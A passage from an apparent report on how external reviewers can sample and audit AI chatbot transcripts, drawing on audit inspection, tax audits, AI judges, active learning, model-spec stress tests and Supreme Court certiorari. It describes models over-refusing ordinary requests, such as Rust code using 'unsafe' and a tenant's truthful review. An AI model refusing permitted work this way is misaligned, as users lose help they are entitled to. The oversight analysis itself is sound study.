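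Transcripts have no dollar value to weight selection by, so a reviewer could instead use the number of users who received much the same answer, or a rough severity score. Either would share a weakness of monetary unit sampling, which is good at finding overstated items but poor at finding understated ones. An invoice entered at $10 that should have been $10,000 has almost no chance of being selected, and the same is true of a dangerous conversation that the scoring system rated as trivial.

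### How the PCAOB mixes its selections

The PCAOB faces a problem much like an external reviewer's when it inspects audit firms. Its *Basics of Inspections* explains that the PCAOB picks most of the audits it reviews because it believes they carry a heightened risk of material misstatement. It considers economic trends, developments in the client's industry, changes in the client's market value, the audit partner and the firm's inspection history. It picks the rest at random, to keep its choices unpredictable. The firm has no say in the selection. Inspectors read only parts of each selected audit, and the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* warn readers not to treat an inspection report as an overall rating.

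The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) shows both selection methods in use at one large firm. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits. They chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies emerging topics chose the other four. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in eight audits, all from the 48 chosen by risk.

Finding no deficiencies in 12 random audits isn't enough to show that KPMG's ordinary audits are sound. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 25 percent on their deficiency rate (the exact figure is 22 percent). The rate among the risk-based picks was 17 percent, so ordinary audits could be just as bad as the risky ones. Earlier years also give some reason for doubt. In 2024, inspectors found deficiencies in 12 of 48 risk-based picks and 1 of the 16 others, but in 2023 the figures were 11 of 43 and 4 of 15, so choosing by risk didn't produce a higher share of deficient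 audits that year.

In 2015 the PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, publicly raised the question of whether some random selection would show how pervasive audit deficiencies were (Whitehouse, 2015). Board member Jeanette Franzel said the random-selection project should give a broader picture of audit quality, especially at the four largest firms, according to CFO magazine. Today the PCAOB says it selects at random to be unpredictable, and it states that its selections are not a representative sample.

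This became a practical problem in August 2026, when the PCAOB published unusually good results for the four largest firms. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in a year, and at Ernst & Young from 28 percent to 5 percent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of the overall drop arising by chance at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the regulator has become more lenient, since the government has replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but describes this as speculation. It also raises the possibility that the PCAOB changed how it selects audits.

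That kind of calculation can rule out chance, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspectors chose easier audits to review, or inspectors became more lenient. A large enough random sample, drawn the same way each year, would at least have ruled out the choice of easier audits, but twelve audits per firm are too few. If a firm's true deficiency rate fell from 20 percent to 8 percent, inspectors would expect to find two or three deficient audits among the twelve in the first year and about one in the second, and they couldn't distinguish that drop from chance.

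Another weakness of risk-based selection is that firms can predict it. PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis, who used to work in the industry, said that firms work out which risky clients the regulator might choose and send "an army of people" to check those files first. The PCAOB then picks about 55 audits out of thousands, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*. Logothetis nevertheless wants inspectors to make more use of the firms' own risk assessments, which could let them inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know their clients best, but an AI company's risk ranking would be safer to rely on if the reviewer also read a random sample of the transcripts the company ranked as harmless.

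### Weighting a mixed sample

A reviewer who reads risky transcripts more often than others can't simply divide the violations by the number read. The standard correction is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Each violation found counts as 1/π violations, where π is the inclusion probability of the transcript:

estimated violations in the pool = sum of 1/π over the violations found

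A transcript with a 3 percent chance of selection counts as 33.3 transcripts each time it is drawn, so over many draws its average contribution is one, as it should be. Because this holds for every transcript, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average even if the reviewer chose the risk groups badly.

Suppose a company's monitor has flagged 10,000 of the 1,000,000 transcripts in a pool. Reviewers read 300 randomly chosen flagged transcripts and find 90 violations. They also read 300 randomly chosen transcripts from the 990,000 unflagged ones and find one violation. Each flagged transcript had a 300/10,000 chance of being selected, so each violation found in that group represents about 33.3 violations, and the 90 together represent 3,000. Each unflagged transcript had a 300/990,000 chance, so the one violation represents 3,300. The estimate for the pool is 3,000 + 3,300 = 6,300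 violations, or 0.63 percent.

Of the 600 transcripts read, 91 contained violations, a raw rate of about 15 percent. A newspaper that reported this as the chatbot's violation rate would overstate it by a factor of 24.

More than half of the estimate comes from one transcript. If the reviewers had happened to draw a different set of unflagged transcripts, the result could have looked quite different:

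| Violations among the 300 unflagged transcripts | Estimated violations in the pool | Estimated rate | Share of violations that the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.30% | 100% |
| 1 | 6,300 | 0.63% | 48% |
| 2 | 9,600 | 0.96% | 31% |

That one violation also determines whether the monitor looks excellent or poor. Finding one violation in 300 transcripts gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 80 to about 18,000 violations among the unflagged transcripts, compared with about 2,500 to 3,500 among the flagged ones. Reporting this honestly means giving both ranges and stating that one transcript accounts for most of the estimated total.

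A second person should also read any violation found among the unflagged transcripts. If readers mistake one harmless transcript in 300 for a violation, that error could produce the entire 3,300. A second reading of the 90 flagged violations matters less to the estimate, since removing one changes it by only 33.

Splitting the reading equally between the two groups still finds many more candidates for the docket, with almost no loss of precision. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is about 3,300 violations. If the estimated rates are correct, a simple random sample of 600 from the whole pool would have a standard error of about 3,200 but would find only about four violations, compared with the 91 found in the mixed sample.

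If the reviewer cared only about estimating the rate precisely, the best split of the 600 readings would give each group a share proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Here that means about 45 flagged transcripts and 555 unflagged ones. This split would lower the standard error to about 2,500, but it would also reduce the expected number of violations found to about 15. The right split therefore depends on how much the reviewer needs cases to rule on as well as a precise estimate. The later discussion of how to divide a docket covers this choice.

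No weight in the estimator can make up for transcripts that had no chance of selection. If the company withholds every conversation that mentions a lawsuit, no calculation on the remaining ones will show how many violations that group contains. Complaints such as the tenant's also have to stay out of the rate, because their chance of selection is unknown.

### Choosing tax audits without losing the estimate

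Tax authorities also want to catch individual errors and to know how common errors are. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It separately audits suspicious returns to collect money, and doesn't use those results for the estimate. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

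The researchers used the random audits from 2006 to 2014. The IRS had already examined all of these returns, so the researchers could let a method choose among them and then look up what the audits had found. In each simulated year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using 500 pieces of information about each return. A statistical model predicted how much unreported tax an audit would uncover. Audit results arrived late, as they do in reality, so each method had to pick at random for the first two years. The researchers repeated the exercise 20 times on different subsets of the data.

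The simplest method, called greedy, always chose the 600 returns with the highest predictions. The researchers' own method, adaptive bin sampling, grouped returns with similar predictions into bins. It then picked a bin at random, with high-risk bins more likely to be picked, and chose a return at random within that bin. Every return had a known probability of selection, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimator could estimate the average for the population. A setting controlled how strongly the method favoured risky returns.

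The table shows results for five of the methods Henderson and colleagues compared. Bias is the average error of the population estimate, and spread is the standard deviation of that error across the repeated runs. The last column shows the share of audits that found less than $200.

| Method | Unreported tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
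| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with some random picks | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, highest yield | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Selection with adaptive bins found about 5 percent less money than greedy selection but almost eliminated the bias. The lower-spread version found 3.2 times as much money as random selection, with a spread about 1.7 times as large.

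The spread is a serious drawback. If the two kinds of error are combined (by adding their squares and taking the square root), the typical error is about 25 percent for the better of the two adaptive versions, 19 percent for greedy selection, 15 percent for the random sample and 10 percent for greedy selection with some random picks. Someone who wanted a single best guess for one year might reasonably choose the last method.

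Henderson and colleagues reject that method for most public uses because its bias has no guaranteed limit. It uses the prediction model to fill in the returns that nobody audited, and a bias of 6 percent in these data could be 30 percent in others. An external reviewer has a similar reason to prefer the unbiased method. A company that disliked a published violation rate could attack the reviewer's model, but anyone can check the inclusion probabilities used in a Horvitz-Thompson estimate. Averaging over several periods also reduces the noise in that estimate, while it would not remove a steady bias.

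Going from tax returns to transcripts is a large step. The researchers chose about 6 percent of the available returns, while 600 transcripts are 0.06 percent of a pool of one million, so the weights would be far more extreme. They warn that the greedy method may also do worse in a larger population because it might never find whole groups of unusual returns. The success of a tax audit can also be measured in dollars, but nobody has an equivalent measure for whether a transcript would lead to a good ruling.

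Random selection burdens people differently in tax audits and in reviews of AI conversations. More than half of the random audits found almost nothing, and each of those put an innocent taxpayer through a long examination. Reading a harmless conversation takes none of the user's time, but it exposes something private to a stranger.

### Stretching human review with AI judges

An AI judge, a language model that labels other models' outputs, can read the whole pool for the price of a few hundred human readings. Its labels contain errors, so a rate calculated from the labels alone is biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human readings to measure the judge's errors and correct the rate.

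Suppose a judge labels 1.5 percent of a million transcripts as violations. People then read 600 random transcripts from that pool. The judge labelled 12 of these as violations (2 percent), and the readers confirm nine (1.5 percent). The judge therefore overcounts by half a percentage point, and subtracting that from its 1.5 percent gives a corrected rate of 1 percent for the pool. The human readings alone would have given an estimate of 1.5 percent, but the judge labelled a larger share of the sample than of the pool as violations, so the sample probably had a higher rate of violations.

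The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the judge is poor, although a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. This helps external reviewers, who may have to rely on the company's own monitor. They don't need to trust the monitor, provided that they draw the random sample themselves and people do the final reading.

Active inference goes a step further and sends people more of the transcripts on which the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to do this for a fixed budget. Let G be the cheap judge's rating, H the expensive rating and π the probability of buying the expensive one. The estimate is the average over all transcripts of

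G + (H − G) / π where the reviewer obtained H, and G elsewhere

The second term applies the Horvitz-Thompson correction again, this time to the judge's errors. The best choice is to make π, the probability of obtaining the expensive rating for a transcript, proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that transcript, and to obtain the rating whenever that error exceeds a threshold.

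The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of paired chatbot answers, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the active method needed about 40 percent of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required. No people took part in this test. The expensive rating was the majority of ten verdicts from one of Google's Gemini models, and the cheap one came from a smaller Google model trained to predict those verdicts. On a separate task with human labels, the researchers still found an improvement, but choosing the difficult examples was little better than reading a fixed share at random.

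Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such a review. It depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI judge's ratings can predict. If R² is 0.70, a reviewer with 2,000 AI ratings needs 65 human ratings to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone. More AI ratings would barely reduce the number of human ratings needed, which cannot fall below 200 × (1 − R²), or 60 in this case. These figures come from the formula, not an experiment, and assume that the reviewer knows R², usually from a pilot. If the pilot estimate of R² is too high, the reviewer will collect too few human ratings.

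### When the savings shrink

Rare violations are the hardest case for these methods. If a reviewer sends a fixed share of transcripts to people, the result of Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that the judge's labels help only if the judge makes fewer errors than there are violations. The monitor in the example with 6,300 violations made 10,300 errors, flagging 7,000 harmless transcripts and missing 3,300 violations. Its yes-or-no labels would therefore be useless in this scheme, even though it classified about 99 percent of the pool correctly.

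The reviewer can repair some of this by replacing each label with a probability. In the example, a flag would mean a 30 percent chance of a violation, and no flag a 0.33 percent chance. R² is then about 0.14, so by Kim's formula, using the monitor could reduce the number of human readings by at most 14 percent. The reviewer gains more by also reading flagged transcripts more often. Reading 45 flagged and 555 unflagged transcripts gives the same precision as reading nearly 1,000 chosen at random. That advantage depends on the monitor's errors being concentrated among the transcripts it flags. If the errors were spread evenly across the pool, reading one group more often would not help.

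Kim found a similar limit when a judge is reliable on some topics and weak on others. Moving human readings towards the weak topics saved up to 12.9 percent when R² was 0.8 for one group and 0.1 for the other, but barely 2 percent when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

The results of Koomullil's study of grants depended heavily on technical settings. In a replay with a budget of 100 human labels, an active method had 42 percent less error than sampling in proportion to dollars. The gain almost vanished when the model that converted machine labels into probabilities had the strongest penalty tried. With an uncalibrated model, the purest form of the method did worse than dollar sampling. When some texts had inclusion probabilities close to zero, the confidence intervals missed the true total too often. A reviewer can guard against this by setting a minimum inclusion probability for every transcript,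 however harmless it looks.

Some of the largest reported savings depend on conditions that won't hold for a reviewer of new transcripts. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, estimated models' scores on fixed sets of test questions using up to five times fewer questions than random sampling needed. Their method learns from earlier models' answers to the same questions, and a new conversation has no such history. The method also reduces how often the tested model must be run, whereas an external reviewer mostly needs to save people's time.

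*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of checking how well an AI judge agrees with people. The method draws 20 random sets of items, measures how well the judge agrees with other models on each set, and sends people the set where that agreement is closest to the agreement across the whole pool. This needed 32.5 percent fewer human labels than random selection for the same error, but Unell and colleagues deliberately gave up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate. The method also relies on other models being a fair stand-in for people. In Koomullil's data, three language models all differed from the human answer on 3.8 percent of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2 percent that independent errors would have produced, so agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it looks.

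All of these methods treat the human label as correct. Three people read Koomullil's sample under the same written instructions and agreed on whether a phrase described research in only 77 percent of cases. The estimated total moved by $3.93 billion depending on whose reading Koomullil used, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. A reviewer would have the same problem with refusals like the tenant's. If readers split evenly on whether such a refusal is a violation, reading more transcripts will narrow the confidence interval without settling whether the violation rate should include it.

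## Finding transcripts where the rules are unclear

When readers split evenly over a refusal like the tenant's, the policy may support both answers. A ruling can help a lot in such cases, so a reviewer needs a way to find these transcripts without reading the whole pool. Machine-learning researchers have worked for decades on the similar problem of choosing the few examples that a person should label. Their methods are good at finding disputed cases but much worse at identifying why they are disputed. The cause may be an unclear rule, a clear rule that the model follows badly, or noise.

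### Active learning

A classifier, a system that sorts things into categories, usually learns from examples that people have labelled. In active learning, the classifier chooses which examples they label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates the benefit with 400 artificial data points from two groups. A classifier that learned from 30 random points was 70 percent accurate on the rest, while one that chose its own 30 points reached 90 percent. The gain was smaller on real newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, where 30 labels gave 81 percent accuracy with active learning and 73 percent without it.

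Both examples use uncertainty sampling, which picks the example the classifier is least sure about. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the classifier gives to label y, and the sum runs over all labels. If the classifier gives a recipe conversion a 95 percent chance of complying with the policy, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If it gives the tenant's refusal a 55 percent chance, the entropy is 0.99 bits, almost the maximum for two labels, so a person should read the refusal first.

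Query by committee uses several models and picks the example on which they disagree most. If V(y) of the C members vote for label y, their disagreement is the vote entropy:

−Σ (V(y)/C) log₂ (V(y)/C)

With five members, a unanimous vote scores 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.72 and a 3–2 split scores 0.97.

Votes don't record how sure each judge is. Suppose two judges both put the chance of a violation at 50 percent for one transcript, but for another, one puts it at 90 percent and the other at 10. The average is 50 percent for both transcripts. Settles describes a second measure, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of each judge's probabilities from the committee's average. It is zero for the first transcript and 0.53 bits for the second. The second transcript is more promising for a ruling, because judges confident of opposite answers may be reading the rule differently.

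Either method could fill a shortlist with a hundred near-identical complaints about landlord reviews. Diversity-based selection prevents this. One version, called k-centre, converts each transcript into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together, and then repeatedly picks the transcript farthest from those already chosen. This removes duplicates but favours unusual transcripts. Settles warns that an uncertain example unlike anything else in the pool reveals little about the rest, and describes a correction that multiplies each example's uncertainty by its average similarity to the pool. A transcript with a vote entropy of 0.72 and an average similarity of 0.5 would score 0.36, while an unusual one with 0.97 and 0.1 would score about 0.10. Since a ruling should guide many later conversations, it makes sense to remove duplicates first and then apply this correction.

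### How a ruling differs from a label

Active learning usually assumes that the categories are fixed and that the person's label is correct. Neither assumption holds for rulings.

A label helps a classifier only with transcripts that resemble the labelled one, but the reasons for a ruling can also apply to transcripts that don't. If the tenant's review was acceptable because it was true and concerned a service the landlord had sold, the same reasoning applies to a complaint about a surgeon, even if the two conversations share hardly any words.

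A ruling can also change the categories. The reviewer might decide that "harassment of a private individual" covers two things, abuse and truthful criticism of someone's business. Somebody would then have to reread the transcripts labelled under the old category, and the classifier's old uncertainty scores would be of little use.

Finally, people may contest a ruling. The company might argue that the reviewer misread the policy, or a landlords' association might argue that the policy is wrong. Collecting twenty more labels wouldn't answer either objection. Uncertainty scores are therefore useful for making a shortlist, but they don't show that a case deserves a ruling.

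### A stress test of model specifications

A model specification is a document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used a form of query by committee to look for faults in such documents. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values. In one request, the user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats.

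Models can often answer a neutral request blandly, so the researchers also wrote two more versions of each request, one leaning strongly towards each value. After they removed refusals and failed attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough to draw different behaviour.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus first wrote a scale of seven possible responses for each value, from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favouring it). A model then matched each real answer to a point on the scale. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure:

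D = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, as when six models score 5 on a value and the other six score 2. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The researchers then checked whether disagreement was a sign of faults in OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification public at the time. Three judge models read the whole document and decided by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied. If the rules are sound, at least one of several widely differing answers should be acceptable, so when all five fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

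| Scenarios | At least one model failed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues grouped scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. All five models failed in 0.7 percent of scenarios in the group with the least disagreement and 9.7 percent in the group with the most. Disagreement is therefore a useful first filter, though the judges still accepted at least one answer in about nine out of ten of the most disputed scenarios. A failure by all five models is also only indirect evidence of a fault in the rules, since models from one company may share a flaw. The researchers examined examples to support the link between these failures and faulty rules, but they did not count confirmed faults.

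In one of their examples, a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Refusing would violate the specification's instruction to assume the best of users, but answering would violate its safety restrictions. The specification doesn't list this risk among its prohibitions, so the model can't determine which principle takes priority.

The judges disagreed about a case in which a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the principle of factual accuracy. The specification didn't make clear whether a deliberate omission counts as inaccuracy.

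Such splits were common. The judges' Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.42. If one judge's objection had been enough to count an answer as a failure, all five models would have failed in 49.4 percent of the most disputed scenarios instead of 9.7 percent. For an external reviewer, disagreement among judges about one answer is probably a better clue than disagreement among models. Judges who disagree have at least read the same rule and the same text, like lower courts that interpret one statute differently, whereas models may give different answers for reasons unrelated to the rule.

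### Where disagreement misleads

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) objects that disagreement among models can be a misleading guide to faults in a specification. Models may disagree because of their training or capability, and outsiders don't know which version of a specification a company used to train a given model. Comparing models also won't reveal a fault that they all resolve in the same way.

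The stress test contains examples of both problems. The larger models refused a request for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term, while the smaller models complied. This looks like over-cautious training, not a gap in the rules. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the specification's instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. That finding is debatable because the specification also requires factual accuracy, but a search for disagreement between models would have missed this case.

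Companies' models often break clear rules. *SpecEval* (2025) found a gap of nearly 20 percent between companies in how consistently their models followed their own published guidelines. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec. The prompts were everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, and compliance ranged from 72 percent for the older GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking.

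*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that even if all judge models agreed on how to apply an open-ended rule, their agreement would only hide the rule's ambiguity. A reviewer should therefore also have people read a random sample of the transcripts on which the models and judges all agreed.

### Auditing the text of the rules

Xie and colleagues propose looking for contradictions in the specification itself. Their system, VeriSpec, split the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules, each with the conditions under which it applies and the behaviour it requires. Checking every pair would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so the system sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups. It compared only rules of equal authority, since higher-level rules in the specification already override lower ones.

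Claude Opus 5 then examined each group five times. To report a contradiction, it had to describe a concrete situation where two rules applied, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved the conflict.

This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer asks only for a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and another program will read the output automatically. One rule requires the model to return the translation without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions.

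Requiring evidence made a large difference. Without that requirement, the same model reported 221 candidates from the same groups, and the reviewers confirmed three. Two other methods, giving the model the whole document in a single prompt and giving the document to an AI agent, produced 25 candidates in total and no confirmed contradictions. VeriSpec cost about $56 to run, or $11 per confirmed contradiction, but those figures leave out the time people spent checking the reports.

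Xie and colleagues found real faults that a reviewer could act on, but nobody knows how many their system, VeriSpec, missed. VeriSpec also looks only for conflicts between two rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity that arises in writing a rule from ambiguity that arises in applying it. The tenant's case is mostly the second kind. The rule against harassing private individuals seems clear until a truthful complaint names a landlord. That ambiguity can arise without a conflict with another rule, so VeriSpec would probably miss it.

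The stress test and the text audit both start from invented situations, which may never arise in practice. Settles describes an early experiment in which a program composed its own images of handwriting for people to label, and many contained no recognisable character. A reviewer can use an invented situation as a query to find real transcripts that raise the same question. If a pool of a million conversations contains none, the reviewer can leave that question until later.

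### Ranking cases by their effect on a decision

A reader's answer can be informative without changing what anyone does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, rank cases by how much a human answer would improve the decision. The value of a review is the average, over the answers the reader might give, of

reward of the best action after the answer − reward of the original action after the answer

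A computer-checked proof shows that this average equals the full value of consulting the human when the possible actions and their rewards are fixed.

Suppose a correct decision to flag or pass a transcript scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. A monitor estimates a 50 percent chance that transcript A is a violation, and a reader's answer would move that estimate to either 48 or 52 percent, with equal probability. The monitor's estimate for transcript B is 60 percent, and the answer would move it to either 30 or 90 percent, also with equal probability. Reviewing B raises the expected score by 0.2 points, because half the time the estimate falls to 30 percent, and passing the transcript is then better than flagging it by 0.4 points on average. Reviewing A raises the expected score by only 0.02 points, yet ranking by uncertainty puts A first.

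This can reverse when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If catching a violation earned five points and correctly passing a harmless transcript earned one, flagging would be better whenever the chance of a violation exceeded one in six. Neither possible answer on B would then change the decision, so the review would have no value.

Shah and colleagues tested the ranking on chest X-rays, using a diagnostic model and five radiologists who had each checked the images for five conditions. For each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, they used a ranking to choose which images the radiologist would review, and they treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. The table shows the average gain in reward per image over no review when the radiologist reviewed 10 percent of the images.

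| Rewards | Effect on the decision | Closeness to the decision threshold | Model uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of error equally costly | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| Missed disease five times as costly | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| False alarm five times as costly | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

When all errors were weighted equally, ranking by effect gave a gain about 19 percent larger than ranking by uncertainty. When missed diseases were weighted more heavily, ranking by effect still clearly beat ranking by uncertainty, but it barely improved on picking the cases closest to the decision threshold, and it tied with that method in 22 of the 25 combinations. Most of the benefit came from putting the threshold in the right place.

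The advantage disappears when hardly any answer could change the decision. When false alarms counted as much worse than missed cases, the model's confidence had to exceed five-sixths before a patient was treated, and it rarely came close. In 18 of the 25 combinations, no radiologist's answer would have changed any decision, so no ranking could help much.

The ranking also depends on who decides how serious each kind of error is. When Shah and colleagues ranked images as if both errors were equally serious, although missed disease was actually five times as serious, the list shared no images with the correct one at review budgets of up to 20 percent. For chatbots, someone must decide how much worse it is to help with harassment than to refuse a truthful review. A reviewer who uses such a ranking should publish that choice.

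This approach suits short reviews better than rulings, because a ruling may create a new option, such as writing the tenant's review but refusing to include the landlord's home address. When choosing a docket, it is still useful to ask whether any plausible ruling would change how the company treats similar conversations. On that basis, the docket would include the refusal of the tenant's request but not the wrong deposit deadline.

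In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) address the simpler problem of finding answers that a human editor would correct. They show that the best policy is to select an answer when the probability of an edit exceeds a threshold that rises with the cost of editing. On four sets of reasoning and factual questions, a small model that learned from earlier corrections missed fewer faulty answers than a large language model asked to choose directly. They didn't test whether the corrections improved the AI system. Their method finds mistakes well, but it would rank the deposit error above the tenant's refusal, so it is a poor way to find unclear rules.

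### A test for sorting disagreements

A reviewer who finds a disagreement can run three checks to identify its cause. Everyone involved should use the same version of the policy.

The reviewer first has each judge, human or model, assess the output several times without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the dispute is about models behaving differently, the reviewer also reruns the prompt on each model, as in triage. Guo and Wolfe take the median of five scores from their automated grader. If one judge's verdicts vary about as much as verdicts from different judges, the disagreement is mostly noise, and the reviewer should collect more verdicts before doing anything else.

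If the judges' verdicts stay the same, the second check is whether people agree on what the rule requires. Several people read the user's request and the policy, but not the model's answer, and each independently write down what the model should do and which facts matter. If they agree and the output doesn't match their description, the model misapplied a clear rule, so the case is a bug. If they agree and the output does match, one of the original judges probably made a mistake.

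When raters agree on the facts but split the same way in every case, the rule is the likely cause of their disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes such a dispute over essays from the Thai bar exam. All six raters agreed on which legal citation a candidate had left out, but the marking rules didn't cover such an answer. In all three disputed cases, one examiner took the strict view, two took the generous view, and the three AI judges were in between.

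The third check tests that directly by changing the rule. The reviewer writes two versions of the policy, each stating one reading in a plain sentence. For the tenant's case, one version might permit truthful criticism of a named person's paid services, and the other might forbid naming any private individual in a hostile post. New readers then judge the same transcript, each using only one version. If their verdicts depend on which version they were given, the original rule was unclear and the case is a good candidate for a ruling.

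The verdicts have to change in the predicted direction, because a rise in agreement proves little. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) notes that almost any added example or context can make judges agree more. In its experiment with five AI judges from three companies, clarifying the rules made the judges agree more with one another but not with human readers, so people should make the final judgments in this check.

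Here is how three disputed transcripts might come out:

| Transcript | Repeated verdicts | What readers think the rule requires | Verdicts under the two new wordings | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly curt reply to a customer | Each judge changes sides | Not needed | Not needed | Noise |
| A refusal to write ordinary Rust code | Steady | All agree that the model should help | Not needed | Clear rule, badly followed |
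| The refusal to write the tenant's review | Steady | Readers split | Verdicts follow the wording | Unclear rule |

Steady readers sometimes remain split under both wordings, perhaps because they disagree about a matter of degree, such as how hostile a post must be to count as abuse. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports such disagreements among five annotators on certain borderline cases, even after its researchers used about 50 pilot examples to find and fix gaps in their instructions. A ruling can set a threshold for these cases, but the reviewer will probably need several transcripts from each side of it to show where it falls.

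## Screening petitions as the US Supreme Court does

A search for unclear rules can easily produce several hundred candidates for a docket of twenty. The US Supreme Court faces a similar surplus every year and reduces it through a procedure called certiorari. Someone who has lost in a lower court files a petition asking the justices to hear the case. The justices refuse nearly all petitions, and they don't have to give a reason.

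The latest official count covers the term that began in October 2024, when the Court received 3,856 cases, heard argument in 73, and issued 56 signed opinions, according to its *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). *The Statistics* (2025), an annual tally in the Harvard Law Review, uses the Court's official Journal to count how many petitions succeeded. Its total number of petitions is higher than 3,856 because it includes those left over from the previous term.

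| Type of petition | Considered | Granted full review | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 1,369 | 64 | 4.7% |
| Unpaid | 2,652 | 4 | 0.2% |
| All | 4,021 | 68 | 1.7% |

People who can't afford the filing fee may petition without paying it, and many of them are prisoners with no lawyer. Some of the gap between paid and unpaid petitions probably comes from how well they are written. An external reviewer who relied on users' complaints would similarly favour articulate users.

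The 2025 Term ended in October 2026, but official figures usually appear on December 31. Supreme Court Report's *Questions presented* gives an unofficial count of 4,134 petitions for that term.

### From filing to a vote

The United States has 13 federal courts of appeals, most of which cover a region called a circuit. One circuit's decisions don't bind another, so the same federal law can mean one thing in New York and something else in Texas. The Supreme Court grants review only for "compelling reasons", under criteria reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 10*. Examples include a conflict between courts of appeals or state supreme courts, and an important federal question that the Supreme Court should settle but hasn't. Under Rule 10, the Court rarely grants a petition when the only alleged error is a wrong finding of fact or the misapplication of a correct rule.

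An external reviewer could publish a similar list. It might take a case if readers applying the same rule had reached opposite verdicts, or if the policy didn't answer an important question. But nobody would send it a proper petition. In court, the losing side's lawyer explains why the case meets Rule 10, and the winning side's lawyer can respond that it doesn't. The tenant who wanted a harsh review of a landlord can complain about the refusal, but doesn't know whether other users got a different answer, and the landlord doesn't know the conversation took place. So the reviewer's staff would have to write both arguments, preferably with a different person on each side.

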